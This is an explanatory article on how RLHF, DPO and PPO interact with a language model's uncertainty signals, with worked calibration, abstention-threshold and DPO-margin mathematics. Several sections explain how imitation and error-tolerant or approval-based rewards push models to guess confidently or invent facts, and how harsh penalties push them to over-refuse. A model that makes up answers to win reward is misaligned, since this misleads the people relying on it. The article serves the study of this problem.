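# Preference-based fine-tuning and a language model's own uncertainty

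## What a language model's uncertainty is and how preference training works

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain it to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model, and then tune the base model into an assistant. Part of this tuning is preference training, in which people, or other models in their place, compare answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler, related method.

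Language models also make things up, often in the same tone they use for facts. Yet several measurements on a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, without anyone looking up the correct answers. So researchers have tried to tune models to act on these measurements, such as by answering "I don't know" when appropriate. They have also found that preference tuning can make these measurements less reliable, even though it would have to depend on them.

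### Five readings of one answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models thousands of questions like which country won gold in the men's team all-around in gymnastics at the 1948 Summer Olympics. The answer is Finland. A model that partly knows this might, if asked ten times, answer Finland six times, Switzerland three times and Hungary once.

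The most direct measure of a language model's uncertainty is its output probability. The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product over all tokens is the probability of the whole answer. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the T-th root of this product, where T is the number of tokens. This requires nothing beyond generating the answer, provided the developer exposes the probabilities. However, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Finland", "It was Finland" and "Finland won", split the probability among them, so uncertainty about phrasing looks like uncertainty about the fact. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that even in multiple-choice tests, the result depends on which tokens count as the answer.

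P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is true, and it requires a second run through the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model the question with the model's own proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability of (A). The extra run takes little compute, but the prompt needs some worked examples. Without them, P(True) was badly calibrated and stayed near 50%. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers first also helped, more on short answers than on long ones. A remaining weakness is that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible.

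Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, here 0.6 for Finland. Semantic entropy measures the same spread over all the answers at once. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten samples per question and put two samples in one cluster if each entailed the other. They then computed the entropy over clusters, which in its simplest form is

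$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples in cluster $k$. For the gymnastics question this gives 0.90 (with natural logarithms). Ten agreeing samples would give 0, and ten different answers 2.30. The price is ten generations plus the clustering, and the clustering can go wrong: in one case it separated answers giving a full date from an answer giving only the year, and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful. The more serious gap is consistent error. Had the training data repeated "Switzerland" often enough, all ten samples would agree and the entropy would be zero.

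Anyone can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This verbalised confidence is available through any chat window and needs no labels. Along with hedges and refusals, it is the measure of uncertainty that users see. But the percentage is itself generated text, and it changes with the phrasing of the request. When it is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked the information or failed to express it.

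The last reading comes from the model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer computes, rather than from its output. A small classifier (a "probe") can learn to predict from them whether an answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model later answered correctly and those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is its position along that direction. Training took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 160 labelled questions were enough for robust results. A probe trained on trivia also worked on questions about cities, birth years and, less well, medals, but it did little better than chance on grade-school maths problems.

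Probes of this sort need access to the model's internals and labels showing which answers were correct. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoid the need for these labels by predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness. Like semantic entropy itself, they presumably miss errors that the model makes consistently.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gaps:

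$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share that are right and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. A score of zero is perfect. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

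Take a model that answers ten questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points |
| 85% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 65 points |

The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.40, which is very poor. The AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of the 25 pairs, and the two tie in 8. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. The model therefore ranks its answers well, but its percentages are far from its actual accuracy. Relabeling 95% as 80% and 85% as 20% would reduce the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.80. Conversely, a model that reports 50% on all ten questions has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

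Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure in deployment, because it does not measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They are right when a user reads "95%" on a screen. But a system that only has to withhold its least confident answers needs a good ranking, which AUROC does measure, and some labelled examples to set the cut-off.

Semantic entropy ranked answers best in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and chat or instruction-tuned model, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed from output probabilities and 0.687 for a classifier on hidden states. But P(True) improved with model size, so the order may not hold for much larger models. A probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia beat the best of several alternatives, including verbalised confidence,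 by 5 to 22 AUROC points on questions about cities and notable people. Long reasoning before the answer makes probing harder. For one reasoning model in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe reached only 0.64, while a more flexible one recovered part of the loss and reached 0.76.

### What pretrained models could predict about themselves

Work on training with these signals builds on experiments by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When a prompt listed lettered options, the largest models' probabilities over the options were well calibrated across a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but even the 52-billion-parameter model was poorly calibrated when one option was replaced with "none of the above". On open questions, the largest model's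 answers were right far more often when it gave them a P(True) above 50% than they were overall.

The team then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They called this predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they drew 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. On unseen trivia the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. After training on trivia only, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on grade-school maths problems and 0.606 on completing stories. On unfamiliar tasks its confidence was often far off, usually too low.

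In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They drew 50 samples per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including very small ones, so the dependence on size that Kadavath and colleagues saw did not reappear with this measure of confidence.

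Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the text that actually follows. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence slightly would reduce its loss. Long training should make such an easy correction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contains a similar argument about rescaling probabilities. But to make the correction, a model must be able to anticipate the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. It usually cannot do this when it reasons step by step first, and the base models were miscalibrated on maths when they reasoned this way. They were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the samples gave it.

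Other recent measurements mostly agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.017 and 0.018 for two base models on 22,267 factual questions, before tuning raised both many times over. One exception is a small base model in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which had an ECE of 0.220 at sorting user requests by purpose, with output probability as the measure of confidence.

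Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked assistants that people use to predict their own success on tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most still separated successes from failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at separating them, although among Anthropic's Claude models, the newer and larger ones tended to be better.

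### From imitation to preferences

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised November 2026) divides current post-training into three parts: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on answers that a program can check. RLHF drew much of the interest in post-training in early 2023, and it now dominates preference tuning, where the goals are style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

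The classic recipe is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, in this case for about 13,000 prompts. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

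where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it assigns, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the example answer of $T$ tokens. $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over examples. This is the pretraining loss with the prompt left out of the sum.

InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. Since this loss heavily penalizes confident errors, the extra passes may already have made the model less calibrated. Imitation also trains a model to give the demonstrated answer, such as "Finland", whether or not it learned the fact in pretraining, which is one argument for using rewards.

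Next comes the reward model, which gives each answer a score. OpenAI's contractors, about 40 people, ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

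Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with weights $\phi$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. A difference of 0 gives each answer an even chance, and a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, which is about how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed (72.6%). Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so no particular score means "true".

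The reward model in this formula takes only a prompt and an answer as input, with no information about how the answering model arrived at the answer. An unhedged "Finland" gets the same score whether the model would give that answer nine times in ten or twice in ten. Uncertainty can affect the reward only if it shows in the text, as a hedge or an "I don't know", or if someone builds the comparisons with that uncertainty in mind.

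The tuned model should now score well without straying too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the collection of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model being tuned samples the answers itself. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the tuned model's probabilities and the reference model's, and it is zero when the two agree. $\beta$ controls how strongly divergence from the reference model is penalized. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text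 on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a single high-scoring one.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi^*$, the best possible tuned model for the reward $r$, multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using $\beta=0.05$ for many of its runs. At that setting, if Finland's reward were 0.1 higher than its rivals', its probability would rise from 60% to 92%, even though the model had learned nothing new about 1948.

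In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ over all possible texts, so RLHF approaches the solution step by step, classically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model samples answers and the reward model scores them. The score lands on the last token of each answer, while every token pays its share of the penalty for leaving the reference model. A further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better things turned out after token $t$ than expected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, then maximise

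$$J_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over sampled tokens and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that did the sampling. The clip function cuts that ratio off at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If "Finland" had a probability of 0.60 and a positive advantage, pushing it beyond 0.72 in one round would earn nothing more. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, clipping brought the average to 0.82, and training with no limit at all ended at −0.39. Clipping restrains only a single round of updates, however. Many rounds can still carry a model a long way, and only the penalty in the reward holds it near the reference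 model.

DPO gets rid of the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of tuned to reference probability, plus a term containing $Z(x)$. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

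$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u_w-u_l)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad u_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios of tuned to reference probability for the preferred and rejected answers, and the other symbols are as before. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get the most weight. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may contain another model's answers. In that case, a pair that ranks "I don't know" above "Switzerland" fits the uncertainty of the model that wrote those answers.

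### Three separate questions

Can preference training make a model's behaviour depend on its uncertainty signal? If so, the tuned model would hedge or abstain on the 1948 medal and name the capital of France without hedging, and it would do this because of the signal, not because, say, it hedges on all questions about sport. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some link already exists. When models answered "I don't know" without being prompted to, those answers went with low probe scores. But a model can also represent information that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open base models on whether negated statements were true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several models' own answers made no use of it, and post-training fixed this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German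 text, post-training made the answers worse on average. Tuning can evidently strengthen or weaken the link between what a model represents and what it answers.

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure may still use an answer key. A more ambitious approach replaces human labels with the model's own signal, rewarding it for confidence or self-agreement. With six samples out of ten for Finland, rewarding the majority answer would teach the model the right answer, but the same procedure would have reinforced the error if the majority had been for Switzerland. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, so the usefulness of training without labels depends heavily on how common consistent errors are in fields where nobody can check the answers.

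The difference between ranking and calibration matters most for whether the uncertainty signal survives preference training, and the answer may differ across the five readings. If tuning only inflates every confidence, as in the table of ten answers, a rescaling fitted on labelled data can correct this. But no rescaling can restore the ranking if tuning leaves the model equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

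## What theory says about rewards and confidence

Training a model to reproduce correct answers can teach it to make answers up. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued this in a lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. As a remedy, he proposed rewarding the model for its own answers so that it learns when to answer and when to say "I don't know". This only works if the reward depends on whether the answer is true, but preference training mostly rewards what people like.

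### Why imitation teaches guessing

In the talk, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman describes a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts. Fine-tuning teaches the model to turn that graph into answers. Suppose one training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "sci-fi". The model has this fact from pretraining, so it learns only to give the answer it has. If another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", is missing from the graph, the model learns to name a film whether or not it has the name. Training on wrong answers can also teach a model to withhold facts it has. The people who write the examples can't avoid either problem, because they don't know which facts a given model contains.

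The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote up the argument the same month, limiting it to questions that a model must answer from memory, as opposed to summarising a supplied text or inventing a story. If the model knows the answer, imitation strengthens the habit of answering from what it knows. If it doesn't, it may memorise the example, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise from the example and learn to answer without knowing. Goldberg considers this a stronger case for reinforcement learning than two older arguments, that imitation penalises good answers for being worded differently and that learners gain more when someone can tell them they are wrong.

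Goldberg says that the argument "provably holds", but it doesn't establish how much a real model will memorise and how much it will generalise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and only later increased them.

The same problem shows up in the probabilities. Let $h$ be something the person writing the examples knows and the model does not, such as who won the team gymnastics gold in 1948. The best imitation the model can manage is

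$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x)$$

Sampling from this means drawing a winner according to the model's own probabilities, then answering as a person would who had looked it up. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to Finland, 30% to Switzerland and 10% to Hungary, it names Switzerland three times in ten, and sounds just as sure as when it names Finland. It never answers "I don't know", because the person it imitates had looked up the answer. Scale alone doesn't fix this, since a better imitator does the same thing more faithfully.

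In this idealised case, the tone goes wrong under imitation, but the spread of the answers still matches the model's beliefs, so sampling agreement stays calibrated.

Pretraining is a form of imitation too, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a lower bound on the errors it leaves behind. The bound concerns facts with no pattern to them, such as birthdays, which a model can only have read somewhere. With high probability,

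$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-(\text{small terms})$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the base model's answers that are wrong, and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of the training examples whose fact appears only once. The small terms shrink with more data and more possible wrong answers. $\delta$ is a rough measure of miscalibration. It compares the share of the model's own outputs to which the model gives more than a certain probability with the same share for the training texts. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many the data missed altogether.

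The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ because its outputs look nothing like the training text. So any tuning that stops a model from inventing birthdays has to move it away from the distribution that pretraining produced, and therefore somewhat away from the base model's calibration in this narrow sense. The percentages attached to the answers the model does give need not become less accurate.

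### When abstaining pays

Suppose the model now answers for itself and receives 1 point for a right answer, $-c$ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If its answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

So answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50% for $c=1$, 75% for $c=3$ and 90% for $c=9$. For the gymnastics question, answering "Finland" at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.2 points with $c=1$ and −3 points with $c=9$. A designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above $t$ can set $c=t/(1-t)$.

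Goldberg suggests very high scores for right answers, medium-low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, and warns that this is hard to get right. The general threshold shows why. With rewards $R_r$ for a right answer, $R_a$ for abstaining and $R_w$ for a wrong one, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{R_a-R_w}{R_r-R_w}$$

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. Adding the same number to all three rewards, or doubling them all, does not change the threshold.

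With no penalty for errors, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, because the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states this for any test that awards 1 point or 0 and gives abstentions 0. Each question has an answer that earns the point, so whatever the test-taker believes, at least one answer has a positive chance of being correct, and therefore a positive expected score. For example, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

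Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions may still place "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Although benchmarks are not training rewards, developers want their models to do well on them, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards whenever the checking program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

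Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and explaining the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, how cautious a model should be to score best depends on a penalty it doesn't know. If the penalty is stated, one model can score best under all penalties by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. They call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it without asking the model for a percentage, by varying the threshold and comparing accuracy and error rates.

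### What the reward has to get right

The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns the most, but a model can only adopt that behaviour if something inside it separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Take a model that is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half. Its average score per question is:

| Behaviour | $c=1$ | $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|
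| Answer everything | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Answer only the half it is good at | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 |

A model that can tell the halves apart should answer only the questions it is good at under either penalty, while one that can't should answer everything at $c=1$ and refuse everything at $c=3$. Goldberg mentions the overuse of "I don't know" as an open problem. At $c=3$, always refusing is the best policy for a model without a usable uncertainty signal. The signal only has to rank questions well, because the reward sets the cut-off. Schulman is optimistic because models seem able to estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they can answer correctly, and Kadavath and colleagues found the same.

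The model must also say "I don't know" now and then, or there will be nothing to reward. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$, $R_i$ its reward, $J$ the average reward over all responses and $z_i$ the raw score that the model turns into $\pi_i$. The gradient of the average reward is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(R_i-J)$$

On a question the model gets right 20% of the time, with $c=1$, the average reward for guessing is −0.6. If the model abstains once in a thousand tries, the push towards abstaining is 0.0006. If it abstains one time in five, the push is 0.096, which is 160 times as strong. If it never abstains, there is no push. This is why both Schulman and Goldberg want to begin with some imitation. The model first learns from examples how to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit a mistake, and then learns through reinforcement learning when to do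 so.

It is harder to say whether the reward depends on the truth. Schulman conceded in the lecture that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labellers may lack the information to check a claim. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) describes RLHF as a series of stand-ins for the real goal, any of which can lead training further away from it.

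It doesn't take many mistakes by raters to move the threshold. Say they accept every right answer, but also accept a share $f$ of the wrong ones and give them the full point. With $c=1$, answering now pays when

$$p>\frac{1-2f}{2-2f}$$

With $f=0.3$, the threshold falls from 50% to 29%. With $f=0.5$, it is zero, so the model should guess every time, as on a test without penalties.

Even when raters check every fact, a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, as Schulman also pointed out. The abstention threshold depends entirely on those margins. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" in 90% of comparisons, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer in 99%. The Bradley-Terry model turns these into reward gaps of $\ln 9\approx2.2$ and $\ln 99\approx4.6$, so the threshold is 4.6/6.8, or 68%. Swapping the two percentages lowers it to 32%. Either threshold results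 from how consistently the raters picked one answer over the other, not from anyone's choice, and that consistency may have little to do with the harm an error would cause.

To get around the human bottleneck, Goldberg has the model write its own answer and a second model compare it with a reference answer written by a person. The reward then depends on the truth when a good reference exists, but the method doesn't help with questions whose answers no one knows.

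Finally, the training data have to match the knowledge of the model being trained. In spring 2023, many groups were training open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Schulman and Goldberg both expected this to teach the smaller model to state facts that ChatGPT had learned but it had not. Goldberg adds that the smaller model might also learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT could not.

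DPO has the same weakness when its fixed pairs come from another model. One solution is to sample answers from the model being tuned, check them, and rank "I don't know" higher on the questions it usually gets wrong.

But anyone who has checked the model's answers could also use them for supervised fine-tuning, with "I don't know" as the example answer wherever the model tends to fail. Goldberg's conclusion that truthfulness requires reinforcement learning is therefore too strong, though Goldberg uses the term broadly, for any method that scores the model's own answers. The argument does establish that the targets must fit the model's own knowledge. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of scoring new answers throughout training, so the targets are updated as the model changes.

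### How preferences become probabilities

A reward also changes how a model spreads probability over its answers. Since the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the odds between two answers $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

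If raters prefer $A$ in a share $q$ of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model sets the reward gap at $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Putting this into the formula, the odds change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If raters prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability $q=0.8$, then $q/(1-q)$ is 4. With $\beta=0.1$, which *The Alignment Paradox* treats as the default for DPO, ideal tuning multiplies the model's odds of giving $A$ rather than $B$ by $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576. If the model gave both equally often before tuning, it then gives $B$ about once for every million times it gives $A$.

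This table shows how often that model would give $A$ rather than $B$:

| Raters who prefer $A$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at $\beta=1$. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so an actual model is unlikely to match these figures exactly. They show which way the objective pushes the model, and that it pushes strongly even when raters have only a slight preference.

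Suppose raters prefer a plain answer $A$ to the same answer with a hedge, $B$, 80% of the time, whatever the question. Suppose also that the reference model hedges on 90% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones. After optimal tuning, it hedges on about 9 in a million hard questions and 1 in 100 million easy ones. Hedges are still more likely on hard questions, so someone with the exact probabilities could still tell the hard questions from the easy ones. But a user, or a researcher who drew ten samples, would be very unlikely to notice the difference.

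A reward that depends only on the truth also concentrates probability. The tuned model has no answer key for a new question, so the best it can do is weigh each answer by its expected reward. For the gymnastics question with $c=1$ and no option to abstain, the expected rewards are 0.2 for Finland, −0.4 for Switzerland and −0.8 for Hungary. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of Finland against Switzerland rise from 2 to 1 to about 800 to 1, and the model answers Finland 99.9% of the time, although it is still right only 60% of the time on questions like this.

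A model that earns points for being right does best by giving its most likely answer every time. This makes sampling agreement and output probability useless as measures of its confidence. If the same model is allowed to abstain and loses 9 points for each error, it says "I don't know" almost every time, so its uncertainty shows in whether it answers rather than in how much its answers vary. Rewards computed from the model's own confidence would also concentrate probability on its most likely answer, but without checking that answer against a key.

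The objective depends only on the probabilities of the outputs, and many different internal states could produce the same probabilities. The theory therefore doesn't predict how fine-tuning affects a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations. A model might answer "Finland" 99.9% of the time and still have activations from which a probe could predict a 60% chance of being right.

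### The DPO margin

Huang and colleagues prove a related result for DPO in *The Alignment Paradox*. Their margin $\Delta$ is the difference $u_w-u_l$ between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The loss on a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)<0$$

The slope is negative for every finite margin, so a larger margin always means a lower loss. With $\beta=0.1$, its size falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.02 once the odds have shifted by a factor of a million, and to 0.0007 at a margin of 50. The slope does not depend on whether the preferred answer is true or whether the model has any knowledge of the subject.

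Huang and colleagues apply this to facts missing from the reference model, where both answers start out about equally unlikely. They argue that the model, lacking the relevant knowledge, lowers the loss by inflating the scores of its output tokens until it is almost certain of its first token, and therefore of the answer.

The theorem is correct as a statement about the slope, but it treats each pair as having a single, fixed label. Suppose raters disagree, so that the same pair appears with $A$ preferred in a share $q$ of cases and $B$ in the rest. Averaging the two losses gives a slope of

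$$-\beta\,\bigl(q-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr)$$

which is zero at

$$\beta\Delta=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For $q=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, the margin stops growing at 13.9, where the odds have shifted by a factor of $4^{10}$. This is the same million-fold shift as before because DPO comes from the same objective. Disagreement among raters therefore makes the optimum finite, though still extreme. In a data set where each pair appears once with one label, the margin is limited only to the extent that similar pairs with opposite labels pull the same weights in opposite directions. The reward model in ordinary RLHF has a loss of the same shape, so one-sided labels also push its scores apart without limit.

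The theorem alone also doesn't show that a growing margin makes a model confident, because the margin compares only two particular answers. Suppose both start with a probability of one in a thousand, and tuning cuts the preferred one to one in ten thousand and the rejected one to one in a billion. The margin has grown, but the preferred answer has become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. In practice, the effect also depends on the model and how long training lasts. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a single pass over the data did little, and one of the models, Qwen3-8B, showed no runaway growth.

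Their proposed fix is to cap $\beta\Delta$ in the loss, with a lower cap where the reference model is less certain of its first token:

$$M_{\max}=3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

$H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair reaches the cap, it stops contributing to the gradient. The cap falls from 3.8 when the reference model is certain to 1.4 when it spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The cap makes the loss behave a little as though some raters had disagreed. A cap of 1.4 corresponds to an 80% preference. At $\beta=0.1$, this still allows the odds to shift about a million-fold, so it barely constrains a one-word answer. The cap probably matters more for long answers, because their log-ratios add up over hundreds of tokens.

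### Why a preference reward is not a proper scoring rule

There are rewards under which honest confidence is the best policy. A scoring rule gives a stated probability $r$ a score once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if a speaker who believes the true probability is $p$ gets the highest expected score by stating $r=p$, and only then. The standard example is the Brier score. With $\omega=1$ for a right answer and $\omega=0$ for a wrong one,

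$$S(r,\omega)=-(r-\omega)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=-(r-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The speaker cannot control the last term, so the best choice is to make the first term zero. If the speaker's belief is 60%, stating 60% gives an average score of −0.24, stating 95% gives −0.36 and stating 100% gives −0.40.

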